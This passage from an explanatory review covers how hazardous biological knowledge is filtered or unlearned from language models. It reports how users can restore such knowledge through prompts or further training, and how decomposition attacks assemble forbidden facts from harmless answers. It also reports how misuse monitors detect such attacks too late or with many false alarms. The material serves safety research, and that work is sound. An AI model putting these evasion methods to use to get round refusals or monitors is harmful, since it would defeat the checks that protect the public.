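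A filtered model can also appear to have inferred a fact when it has not. *Under the Influence* (2026) compared small models trained on full text collections with models trained on the same collections without the text supporting certain facts. Removing that text lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about those facts by only 3.7 points for one collection and 3.2 for the other. The drop was probably small because the models with the full text had learned few of the facts, rather than because the filtered models had inferred the missing ones. Even the models with the full text did badly on such questions, and in the two collections they had learned only 52 and 261 facts that their filtered counterparts had not.

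### What developers disclose

Rathi and Radford write that most leading AI companies use some basic form of training-data filtering for safety. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data by 2025. None had given precise details of what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they checked that the filter worked.

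*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), a developer's report on a language model called Beam, is only a little more specific. It describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal information from the training data, and lists filters for individual harms as future work. It gives no amounts, error rates or test results for the filtering it describes. A developer's statement that it "filters for safety" therefore doesn't show that the training data contains no hazardous biology.

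Developers of biological models have sometimes been clearer about what they left out. Maiwald and colleagues cite Evo 2, a genome model whose training data excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and ESM3-open, a protein model trained without a large set of viral proteins. The effect of such filtering can still be hard to judge. Other researchers retrained Evo 2 on excluded viruses and improved some of its dual-use abilities, but without an unfiltered version for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the lost ability they restored.

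Some secrecy is reasonable, because someone could use the documents that a filter removes to put the knowledge back. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models, the excluded data and the retraining code for this reason. But a developer could publish how much text it removed, how often its filter makes mistakes and how the model compares with an unfiltered one, without releasing the documents.

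## What happens when the missing knowledge is supplied in the prompt?

A model can use information about a subject missing from its training data when a user pastes in a document or a search tool fetches one. Language models are good at in-context learning, picking up a fact or a task from the prompt without any change to their weights. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *UnUnlearning* that unlearning can't control what a model is able to do, however thorough it is. They call it ununlearning when a prompt gives a model knowledge it has lost or never had.

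### Big striped cats

Their example is a model that defines animals by their features. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big, striped cat, while a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. A developer who wants to stop the model from reasoning about tigers deletes that concept perfectly, but can't delete "big" and "striped" without damaging what the model knows about zebras. A user can then describe a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again.

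If $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the unlearned one and $\hat{X}$ the removed material, the claim is that some prompt makes the two models behave alike:

$$\hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}) \approx M(\hat{X})$$

Retraining from scratch without the material doesn't help, because the retrained model also knows about cats and stripes.

The paper contains no experiment. It assumes that the model can use the information in the prompt and has kept everything else it needs to answer. It also assumes that the user can supply the missing knowledge, but hardly discusses how much the user must already know.

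In Wu and colleagues' notation for deep unlearning, $\Omega(K \setminus U, R)$ is everything that follows, under the rules $R$, from what the model retains. If a prompt adds the facts $P$, the model can work out a removed fact $k$ whenever

$$k \in \Omega\big((K \setminus U) \cup P,\; R\big)$$

If $P$ contains $k$ itself, the user already has the answer and the model only repeats it. If $P$ contains a fragment of $k$, such as the name of Camila Flores's husband in the invented family, the user may learn something new. If $P$ contains only definitions or general background, almost anyone could write it, but the prompt works only if the model has kept all the relevant facts.

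A description of a big striped cat restores the concept of a tiger because, in this example, the concept is just that combination of features. The description doesn't restore the number of tigers in Nepal. A definition can restore a removed concept, but not a specific fact that doesn't follow from anything the model retains. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much hazardous knowledge consists of such facts.

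### When the prompt contains the answer

O'Brien and colleagues tested the first assumption on their filtered models, which had never trained on most of the hazardous biology. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from WMDP's forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer unaided and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model answered the questions both without the abstract ("closed-book") and with it ("open-book").

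The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well on the open-book version, where the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Models with circuit breaking, which scrambles the internal processing of hazardous material, did poorly even with this passage. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model gave it the same resistance. However, no defence the researchers tested withstood further training combined with the passage in the prompt.

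This is good evidence that a model can use knowledge it never stored. But the questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract, so the test mainly measures reading comprehension. It doesn't show that a filtered model could apply the passage to a new problem, as an expert might. In the birth-year experiment by Hu, Gao and colleagues, the model combined two facts from the prompt, but that is a very easy inference.

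### When it contains less than the answer

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) put solved questions in the prompt before each WMDP question. Some came from WMDP, to imitate a person who knows part of a hazardous subject and wants to know more. Others came from 100 harmless questions that another language model wrote on neighbouring topics, or from the school and college biology sections of MMLU.

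The experiments tested five unlearning methods on two models. The table shows results for three of the methods on Zephyr-7B. One of these, erasure of language memory (ELM), trains a model to avoid words that would suggest expertise in the subject.

| Percentage correct on WMDP biology | No solved questions | Solved WMDP questions | Solved questions on neighbouring topics | Solved school and college questions |
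|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.9 | 65.0 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 24.9 | 24.4 | 28.6 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 39.7 | 47.1 | 55.8 |

The solved questions restored nothing after RMU or NPO. They did help after ELM, and the least closely related ones, on school biology, helped the most. These questions are unlikely to contain the missing facts, so most of those facts were probably still in the weights, and the solved questions worked as a cue. Perhaps a run of correct answers moved the model away from answering like a novice, which ELM had trained it to do. The effect was much smaller on Llama-3-8B, where ELM's score rose from 33.2 to at most 39.1 percent.

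The other results are weaker evidence against ununlearning than they look. Versions of Llama-3-8B made with different methods repeatedly scored exactly 24.67 percent, whichever solved questions preceded the test question, which suggests they chose the same letter every time. On the 100 neighbouring questions, most of the unlearned models scored exactly 25 percent once the prompt contained solved questions. A prompt full of biology seems to have stopped these models from answering biology questions at all, so the test couldn't show whether they had learned anything from the prompt.

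The neighbouring questions also test the assumption that the model keeps everything else it needs. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by only about one point, but its score on the neighbouring questions fell from 98 to 47 percent. A crude method may make ununlearning harder than perfect deletion would, because it also damages the harmless knowledge that a user's prompt would build on. Some of that damage can be superficial, though. After ELM, the model scored 28 percent on the neighbouring questions, but 93 percent when it was first shown other solved questions from the same set.

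In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), examples in the prompt also failed to restore forgotten knowledge. The researchers used gradient ascent on Yi-6B, an open-weight model, then gave it five examples from the forget set before each question. Further training did restore the knowledge.

Shumailov and colleagues are concerned with a prompt that supplies the particular piece needed to complete a chain of reasoning. Neither study tests this, because a solved question is usually unrelated to the next one. The claim that a well-chosen fragment can restore hazardous knowledge still rests mostly on argument, supported by simple experiments on harmless facts. The tiger example, in which the user supplies only a definition, rests on argument alone.

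### Does someone with the passage need the model?

O'Brien and colleagues raise an objection to their own open-book result. If a search tool can find the hazardous information, a person can use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little.

The usual reply is that people can find a text without understanding it. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) accept that the information exists elsewhere, but argue that the danger is that a model can explain it step by step to people who lack the education it used to require. A model might also connect a passage with others that the reader would not have thought to combine.

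*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several language models with novices who had only the internet. All the tasks were done on a computer, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours. Across eight sets of tasks, access to the models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. (The paper describes this as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds.) Both groups could search the internet, so the public availability of information did not make the models redundant.

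The one set of tasks with no improvement was a long virology exercise in which every participant received the key scientific paper. Novices with language models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, with the paper in hand, participants had to read rather than search the literature. As the objection predicts, the models gave no measurable help once people had the right document. But this was only one exercise, and it had problems. The researchers accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions and did not give the paper to the models, and some models refused to help.

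Practical work is harder to explain through a screen. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to eight weeks of laboratory work, either with the internet alone or with language models as well. Only 5.2 percent of those with models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. The group with models got further on average, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people in that group reached the step. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no benefit.

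Both studies used models from mid-2025, which are much less capable than current ones. Those models also still had their biological knowledge, so any help they gave may have come from that knowledge and not from explaining what the novices had found. A proper test of the reply would give two groups of novices the same documents and give only one group a filtered model. Until someone does that, it is plausible but unproven that a filtered model helps a person who already has the right text.

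Even if it does, a person using a filtered model still has to find that text and recognise that it is the right one. This is difficult when the information is obscure or scattered, but hardly an obstacle when an ordinary search brings it up.

### When the user is entitled to the information

A model that can't use a passage in its own prompt is safer in one respect, but it also doesn't work properly. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) treat this as a defect of unlearning in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*. They focus on harmless but protected material, such as copyrighted book chapters and personal records. A company may have to remove someone's records from a model, but that person may later paste the same records into a prompt and ask about them.

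One study tested six unlearning methods on two small models, using questions about the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset, with and without the answer in the prompt. All six methods made the models worse at using the answer when it was supplied. In one case, a model unlearned with RMU was asked for an author's full name, which was in the prompt, and replied with a string of repeated word fragments.

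Their remedy, context-aware unlearning, adds a third term to the usual sum of a forget penalty and a retain penalty:

$$\ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r) + \lambda_c\, \mathbb{E}_{(q,c)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, c)\,\big\|\,\pi_{ref}(\cdot \mid q, c)\big)\Big]$$

Here $q$ is a question about the removed material and $c$ is a passage that answers it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the unlearned model's probabilities are from the original model's when both are given the passage, and $\lambda_c$ sets the weight of this term. The first term makes the model less likely to answer from memory, while the new term preserves its ability to answer from the prompt.

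The table shows how the extra term changed the results for two of the methods. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

| Standard → context-aware | Answer not in the prompt | Answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, NPO | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.81 → 0.98 |
| Gemma-2B, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.99 |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.97 |

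With RMU, the models could use an answer supplied in the prompt almost perfectly but recalled almost nothing without it. With NPO, they also recalled slightly more without help. Peng and colleagues tried rewording the passage and splitting the author's name into parts for the model to combine. The context-aware RMU model succeeded both times, but they tested only one question.

For a person's own records, this is clearly an improvement. For hazardous knowledge, it would remove the resistance that circuit breaking showed in the open-book test. A virologist and someone planning an attack may supply the same passage and ask the same question, so no adjustment to the unlearning can help the first without also helping the second, and the developer needs some other way to tell them apart.

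### A separate store for trusted users

O'Brien and colleagues suggest making use of a weakness of filtering, which is that a filtered model can still read material it receives. A company that runs its model on its own servers could train it without dual-use material, keep that material in a separate database, and let the model consult the database only when working for a trusted user. The trusted user would lose less than they usually would from filtering, and nobody else could get the material out of the weights.

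*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a way to decide which users to trust. Experts would sort sensitive topics into categories by field and risk, each with its own check. One category might require proof of identity, and a riskier one a certificate in biosafety. The model would refuse borderline requests unless the user had passed the check for that category.

The open-book test gives this idea only modest support, because looking up an answer in an abstract is much easier than doing research from a collection of documents. A model may reason worse about a subject it knows only from its prompt. It can also make mistakes because it lacks knowledge that no user thought to look up. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) warns that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws may fail to notice or avoid them in new situations.

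An alternative is to keep the sensitive knowledge in weights that the developer can detach. Roland and colleagues' removable modules do this, and could separate as many as 20 topics in small models trained on children's stories, but the method requires training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts existing models. Its method, REX, applies to models whose layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. REX adds new experts and trains them on hazardous text, while the original experts train only on general text and gradually lose the hazardous knowledge. The developer can then give authorised users the full model and everyone else a version without the new experts, after a light application of RMU to remove the remaining hazardous knowledge.

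On one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the new experts lowered the WMDP biology score by 48.4 points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3. After ordinary further training on 250 million tokens, the biology score of the public version, which lacks the new experts, rose from 32.4 to 42.8 percent, while that of a version unlearned with RMU rose from 44.1 to 78.3 percent. However, this comparison overstates how well REX would protect open-weight models. In Jin and colleagues' procedure, the developer keeps the new experts attached during this training, so they can absorb hazardous knowledge, and removes them afterwards. Someone who downloads the public version would have to train it without them.

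A database or removable module doesn't stop an untrusted user from pasting a document into the public version of the model. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs, which is possible only while the model stays on the developer's servers. They expect these filters to be imperfect too, because whether a text is dangerous often depends on context. A refusal can also help an attacker by confirming which questions are worth pursuing.

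## Can harmless answers add up to a dangerous one?

Someone who wants a forbidden fact can ask a model for several harmless facts and work out the forbidden one themselves, without the model ever stating it. Users of statistical databases could do this in the 1970s by subtracting one permitted count from another.

In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of the same threat for language models. They argue that a model could resist every attempt to make it misbehave and still reveal dangerous knowledge.

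### Forbidden outputs and forbidden knowledge

Most safety tests assume a security adversary, Glukhov and colleagues' term for someone who tries to make the model produce a forbidden output. The adversary scores 1 if the model's output for a request $q$ is in $T_q$, the set of outputs the developer wants to prevent for that request, and 0 if it isn't. An inferential adversary wants forbidden information, and can infer it from outputs that are all permitted.

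An attack can succeed in one sense and fail in the other. Some tests count a success whenever the model's reply opens with a phrase like "Sure, here's how", even if the rest is useless, so the security adversary may win without learning anything. Conversely, a model that names the same man as Camila Flores's husband in one conversation and as Wyatt Ross's father in another has produced no forbidden output, but the user can infer that Wyatt is Camila's child.

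Glukhov and colleagues took this approach from privacy research, which moved from removing names to limiting how much a data release can reveal. They want safety researchers likewise to limit what a whole series of answers reveals, as well as checking each answer.

### How much an answer gives away

A limit needs something to measure. Let $p_0$ be the adversary's belief in the right answer to a forbidden question before talking to the model, and $p_1$ the belief afterwards, both as probabilities. Glukhov and colleagues define the leakage as

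$$p_1 \ln \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

If an adversary's belief in the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98 nats. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, the ratio is the same but the leakage is only about 0.02 nats. Multiplying by the final belief separates the two cases, which the logarithm alone would rate equally even though the second adversary still thinks the right answer is almost certainly wrong.

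The measure also depends on how confident the adversary was to begin with. If the adversary's confidence in the right answer rises from 0.6 to 0.9, that counts as only 0.36 nats, because the adversary already leaned towards it. The measure shows how much the model added, so it can be low even when the adversary ends up fairly sure of the answer. It ignores growing confidence in wrong answers, which suits a developer concerned only with attackers learning the right ones.

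In the experiments, the adversary was a small language model, and its belief was the probability it gave to the correct option of a WMDP question. In the paper's first version, from 2024, combined answers leaked more than a standard direct attack, and the difference was statistically significant in three of four comparisons. The model being questioned had filters on its inputs and outputs but had not gone through unlearning.

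### Adding up the leaks

A developer can't check every possible series of questions. Glukhov and colleagues therefore start from a limit on single answers. Suppose that no answer leaks more than $\varepsilon$ on average, whatever the question. They then give this bound for the total leakage from $k$ answers:

$$L_k \le k\varepsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} D_j$$

The first part resembles the differential privacy rule that the limits for separate releases add up. In the second part, $D_j$ measures how strongly answer $j$ depends on the earlier answers once the forbidden answer is fixed.

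The second part can be larger than the first. Suppose one reply is a random digit, and another is the last digit of the sum of that digit and the secret final digit of a door code. On its own, neither reply reveals anything about the secret digit, but together they raise the adversary's belief in the right digit from 0.1 to 1. This is a leakage of 2.30 nats, all from the dependence between the replies. The hidden cell in the commuting table is similar, since each of the other figures in its row reveals little on its own.

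Two answers can together leak more than the sum of what each leaks alone, even if the dependence term, $D_2$, is zero. Glukhov and colleagues say that this term vanishes, and leakage therefore adds up, when the truth about the forbidden question fixes every answer. Suppose one of three children ate a cake, and someone who thinks them equally likely to be guilty gets two answers, each clearing a different innocent child. Either answer alone raises the probability they give the real culprit from 1/3 to 1/2, a leakage of about 0.20 nats. Both together raise it to 1, a leakage of about 1.10 nats. The truth fixes both answers, so $D_2$ is zero and the bound allows only about 0.41 nats.

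The last step of the proof is wrong because it treats a sum over the forbidden answers as if it covered every possible answer. The bound holds for ordinary mutual information, which also includes what the adversary learns about the wrong answers. A developer could therefore still add up the limits on individual responses, but those limits would have to cover everything a response reveals about the forbidden question, including which possibilities it rules out.

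### Answering at random

To show how a developer might enforce a limit, Glukhov and colleagues adapt randomised response, a technique for protecting people who answer sensitive survey questions. With probability $t$ the user gets the model's real answer, and otherwise an empty reply. An empty reply leaks nothing, because chance alone decides when it appears. If the worst possible answer leaks $L$ nats, the average leakage is at most $tL$, so the developer sets

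$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L},\, 1\right)$$

Suppose a developer wants to limit leakage to 0.5 nats over ten questions and ignores dependence. Each question then gets a limit of 0.05 nats. If the worst answer leaks 2 nats, $t$ is 0.05/2, so the model may answer only 2.5 percent of the time. Someone who asks ten questions has a 22 percent chance of getting at least one real answer.

That would make the model almost useless for the questions it covers, and the protection holds only on average. If 40 people each ask the most revealing question once, about one of them gets the answer and learns the full 2 nats. An average limit is less reassuring when one well-informed person could cause mass harm.

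The calculation also requires three things that a developer is unlikely to have. One is the range of beliefs that adversaries might start with. A fact that is almost useless to someone new to the subject can complete the answer for someone who already has the other pieces. If the developer assumes that adversaries may have every piece but one, almost any relevant answer could supply the last piece, so the model has to refuse nearly everything. If the developer assumes that adversaries know less than that, the limit doesn't hold for anyone who knows more than assumed.

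*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) addresses a similar problem by testing how well a strong adversary can use harmless replies to infer a yes-or-no fact about a secret in a model's prompt. The adversary knows the model and how likely each kind of prompt is. Testing an actual adversary is more practical than searching over all possible beliefs, but it gives only a lower bound on the leakage, and a developer who promises safety needs an upper bound.

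The developer also has to specify the forbidden questions and their answers, and the limit would not cover a question nobody had thought of.

Finally, the developer has to know how many questions an adversary will ask. With 100 questions instead of ten, the same total budget allows real answers only 0.25 percent of the time. Counting only one model's answers may also underestimate what an adversary can learn. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that several models together could enable misuse at much higher rates than any of them alone, even when each was safe.

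Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, approach the number of questions from the other side, by estimating how many an adversary needs. If each reply reveals $I$ nats about the target on average, and the adversary accepts an error rate of $\delta$, *Bits Leaked per Query* gives the minimum as

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{I}$$

At 0.05 nats per reply and an error rate of 1 percent, the formula gives about 92 questions. It is a rule of thumb that works best when each reply reveals a little, since one clear reply can settle a yes-or-no question regardless of the formula. Kaneko and Baldwin tested it on seven models with several kinds of attack, including attempts to restore unlearned information. Attacks needed about a thousand queries when the model revealed only its answers, about a hundred when it also revealed the probabilities behind its words, and a few dozen when it showed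 its full reasoning. A developer can therefore slow such attacks by hiding the probabilities and reasoning, without refusing more questions.

### The cost to honest users

Randomised response is a blunt method, and a cleverer one might refuse less. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any method with a leakage limit still has a cost. For an honest user, the information gained from one answer is at most

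$$\varepsilon + H + I_{perm}$$

$H$ measures how uncertain someone who already knew the forbidden answer would still be about the honest user's answer. $I_{perm}$ is the information that makes an adversary more confident in permitted answers to the forbidden question. The bound has to hold for every forbidden question and every adversary the developer considers, so the smallest total applies.

For a user who asks about medieval poetry, $H$ is large and the limit doesn't make the answers less useful. If a vaccine researcher needs exactly the fact that an attacker needs, $H$ is zero, and the researcher can learn no more than $\varepsilon$, apart from information that points towards other answers. The theorem formalizes the familiar problem of dual-use knowledge. It doesn't show how often honest and forbidden questions overlap this much, which determines how much usefulness would be lost in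 practice.

### What removal adds

Filters and random refusals restrict access to the knowledge but leave it in the model. Removing it should reduce $L$, the most that a single answer can leak, because a model without the specialised parts of a subject has less to leak. If the theory is roughly right, the model would then also need to refuse far fewer questions. The table gives the share of questions that a model could answer with a total budget of 0.5 nats, again ignoring dependence.

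| Most that one answer can leak | 10 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| 0.2 nats | 25% | 2.5% |
| 0.05 nats | 100% | 10% |

Nobody knows which row describes a real model after unlearning or filtering. The reduction may be small if the model keeps the supporting facts. Glukhov and colleagues call unlearning a promising defence against inference, provided researchers develop methods with guarantees.

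The 2025 version of their experiment included one unlearned model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct treated with RMU. Combined answers from this model leaked about as much as before. The unlearning was far from complete, however, so this is weaker evidence against removal than it first appears. The researchers lacked the resources to tune RMU for so large a model and reused settings from a smaller one.

| Percentage correct | Before RMU | After RMU |
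|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 81.9 | 44.2 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 56.2 | 29.9 |
| WMDP chemistry | 63.7 | 53.7 |
| MMLU | 82.4 | 76.0 |

The forget set covered biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry, and the biology score stayed well above chance. The unlearned model may still have had plenty of specialised knowledge to leak, or it may have lost that knowledge but kept enough general science for the small model to work out the answers.

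Less worryingly, some of the measured leakage may not have come from the questioned model's knowledge. WMDP's questions are often guessable, and reading any text about the subject might help a small model pick the most likely option. To check, researchers could repeat the test with answers from a model that had never trained on the subject, such as one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. If the small model improved just as much, the leakage figures would mostly reflect better guessing or general knowledge. If it improved much less, removing the knowledge would protect considerably against this threat.

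Glukhov and colleagues also found that some purely factual questions probably can't be usefully broken down into smaller ones. If a developer really removes the answer to such a question from a model, users shouldn't be able to reconstruct it from that model's harmless answers. The threat is greater for conclusions that follow from several ordinary facts.

### Keeping track of earlier answers

Glukhov and colleagues' bound assumes that the developer treats each conversation separately. A developer who kept track of earlier questions could answer most new ones and refuse only those whose answers would combine with earlier answers into something dangerous.

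La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reflections and Fragments* that some memory of earlier questions is necessary. A clerk at a statistics office, for example, might be forbidden to reveal the number of people in town A who cycle to work. A caller asks how many people there commute by train. If the caller already knows the total number of commuters and the number who drive, the answer gives the secret away. For any other caller, it is harmless. A clerk who hears only the current question can't tell these callers apart and must either refuse both or risk revealing the secret.

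Remembering the last ten questions doesn't solve this, because the question about drivers may have come earlier. La Malfa and colleagues show that no fixed number of recent questions is enough in general. They propose a "watchman", a running record of everything in the exchange that matters for safety. Under stated assumptions, a model with an exact watchman can avoid every failure and still answer some harmless questions.

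La Malfa and colleagues also prove that an exact monitor may need exponentially many states, though recording the current state can take little memory. If the clerk has to remember which of 30 figures a caller has received, there are $2^{30}$ possible records, more than a billion, but each takes up only 30 bits. Working out which combinations are dangerous is harder. They show that this can take exponentially many checks if the developer knows nothing about how the pieces fit together. Real subjects do have structure, so a monitor may do much better than the worst case, but this isn't guaranteed.

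### Tests that judge the whole series

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested whether a user's history helps in practice. They needed harder questions than WMDP's, because two Claude models answered more than 99.9 percent of those without refusing. Their set includes 50 biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse and weaker models usually get wrong. A weaker model did better on these when it was given combined answers to harmless-looking questions. Splitting up questions that a stronger model would answer directly made the results worse, which suggests that the technique helps only by getting around refusals.

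Brown and colleagues measure how well monitors detect this attack by AUC, the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. A safety filter that saw one question at a time scored only 0.60, or 0.76 after training on examples of the attack. Adding each user's history raised the trained filter's score only to 0.79, but raised a larger model's from 0.71 to 0.86. A monitor therefore needs to be capable enough to use the history. Even the better monitor made many mistakes, and using history works only if the provider can trace all the questions to one user.

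Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, also follow users across separate sessions, but they record which components of a known harm each user has obtained. Experts therefore have to list those components first.

A monitor can also detect misuse too late. For *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) collected about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. Some contain harmful tasks that a user had split into harmless-looking requests, and others contain harmless tasks of the same form. The researchers marked a window in each harmful transcript, from when the agent first committed to something harmful until it carried out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first warning falls inside this window, which was typically ten messages long for split-up tasks.

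Across 17 versions of the monitors, the best approach reached an AUC of 0.95 on split-up tasks when timing didn't matter. But every monitor was poor at giving its first warning within the window. This is a serious weakness for hazardous knowledge, because the provider can't take back an answer once the user has read it. However, the benchmark concerns agents that act, and it is easier to identify when an agent sends an email than when a reader has learned enough.

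False alarms are another problem. Pramod and colleagues compare monitors at a false-alarm rate below 10 percent. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is collecting pieces of something dangerous, and that a monitor catches 90 percent of these users but also flags 10 percent of everyone else. Among a million users, it would catch 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag about 100,000 others. A provider could review everyone flagged more closely, but could hardly ban them all.

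*FUSE* (2026), an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, scores a model on its whole conversation with an increasingly insistent adversary. The score covers four qualities, including how well the model contains risky information and whether it keeps resisting over several rounds. An empty reply gets nearly full marks, because the test measures the service as customers receive it. A high score could therefore mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that a filter blocked its answers.

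These later evaluations test monitoring, and none of them compares a model before and after removal. Monitoring works only while the provider sees the questions, so it can't protect an open-weight model.

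## How far does the comparison with statistical records hold?

In both statistical records and models, the information withheld is connected to the information that remains. A reader can work out a hidden cell from the totals around it, and a model can work out who Wyatt Ross's mother is from his father's marriage. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* argues that a model may likewise rebuild a real hazardous capability from harmless knowledge it kept, even after a developer has removed specific chemistry or cybersecurity knowledge.

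Outside information weakens protections in a similar way in both fields. In 2006 the film service Netflix published a random sample of its customers' ratings, with the names removed, for a contest. As *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* recounts, researchers matched many of the customers to public reviews on another website and so learned about films those customers had rated only on Netflix. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, points out that the safeguards in this and similar cases worked as designed, but the designers had chosen the wrong goal, one that ignored what people could find elsewhere. A developer who aims only for a low WMDP score makes the same mistake, because the test doesn't cover what a user can add in a prompt.

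Disclosures also accumulate. Dwork warns that overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy, and that researchers can only delay the loss. An agency can limit its disclosures by deciding how many tables to publish, but a chatbot answers whatever its users ask.

So the comparison is a good guide to how reconstruction happens. It is a worse guide to what would prevent it.

### Records and scientific facts

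A census record describes one person and usually comes from one source, while a scientific fact may appear in textbooks, papers, lecture notes and forum posts. Someone can learn a stranger's census answers only from the census or from people who know the stranger, but could in principle rediscover a scientific fact by experiment even if every written source vanished. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* calls privacy the most viable use of unlearning for the related reason that it involves specific, identifiable pieces of data rather than a broad capability.

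Unlike an agency, a developer also has no full list of what it has released, so it has to guess what the model has learned. *Confess What You Know* (2026) found that memorised material left out of the forget set stays in the model, and that gradient ascent on material the model never learned erases nothing and severely damages the model's other abilities. Most of the damage in these experiments came from the unseen material, so a cautious developer who adds extra texts to the forget set may badly damage the model.

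When a statistical table reveals someone's income, the breach is complete as soon as another person reads the number. Hazardous knowledge does harm only when someone acts on it, which also takes skill, materials and judgement. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, give the example of a model that suggests formulas for new drugs. The model can't establish on its own that a molecule is safe to take, which requires laboratory work and trials. Counting recovered facts can therefore overstate the danger, because a fact may be worth little to someone who can't use it. It can also understate the danger if the model helps by explaining a text that the person already has.

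### Why differential privacy lets science through

Differential privacy, a method for protecting statistical records, limits how much one record can change any published output. Developers can apply it to training by capping each example's effect on the weights and adding random noise to every update. However, it is designed to let models learn general knowledge, which makes it less useful against hazardous knowledge.

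Dwork explains this with a parable. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, which raises the insurance premiums of a smoker called Mary. Her premiums go up whether or not she took part in the study. Differential privacy does not prevent this harm because it protects her only from the effects of taking part.

*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), by Dwork and nine other specialists, relies on this distinction. Another team had predicted the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses, using 2010 census data to which the Census Bureau had applied trial versions of its 2020 privacy method. The predictions were about as accurate as those made from the 2010 data without the new method, and the team concluded that the method might not protect everyone's privacy. The specialists replied that such predictions rest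 on patterns in the whole population, and that to count them as violations is to "define science to be a privacy attack".

That is a good answer for a census. With hazardous knowledge, the science is what the developer wants to withhold.

*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), a paper about the 2020 census, objects for the same reason to tests that compare what an attacker could learn with and without a data release. Such a test would count the discovery that smoking causes cancer as a privacy breach. Glukhov and colleagues' leakage measure for language models does make such a comparison, and it has to, because general facts can also be dangerous.

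Dwork gives a further reason why statisticians gave up on that kind of limit. A good cipher can keep an eavesdropper from learning anything about a message, because only the intended reader has the key. A statistical agency can't use a key this way, because the analyst it wants to inform and the attacker it fears may be the same person. A developer with anonymous users has the same problem, and proposals to verify users before answering dual-use questions would, in effect, give a key to those who pass.

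### A fact in a hundred documents

Repetition weakens the guarantee as well. Suppose that $m$ training documents contain a fact. Let $D_0$ be the full training data, $D_1$ the same data without the first of those documents, and so on down to $D_m$, which has none of them. Each dataset in this chain differs from the next by one document, so each step can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$:

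$$\Pr[M(D_0) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_1) \in S] \le \dots \le e^{m\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_m) \in S]$$

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule for deleting several records from a model. The table shows the largest ratio the guarantee permits.

| Documents that contain the fact | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ |
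|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 22,000 | $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ |

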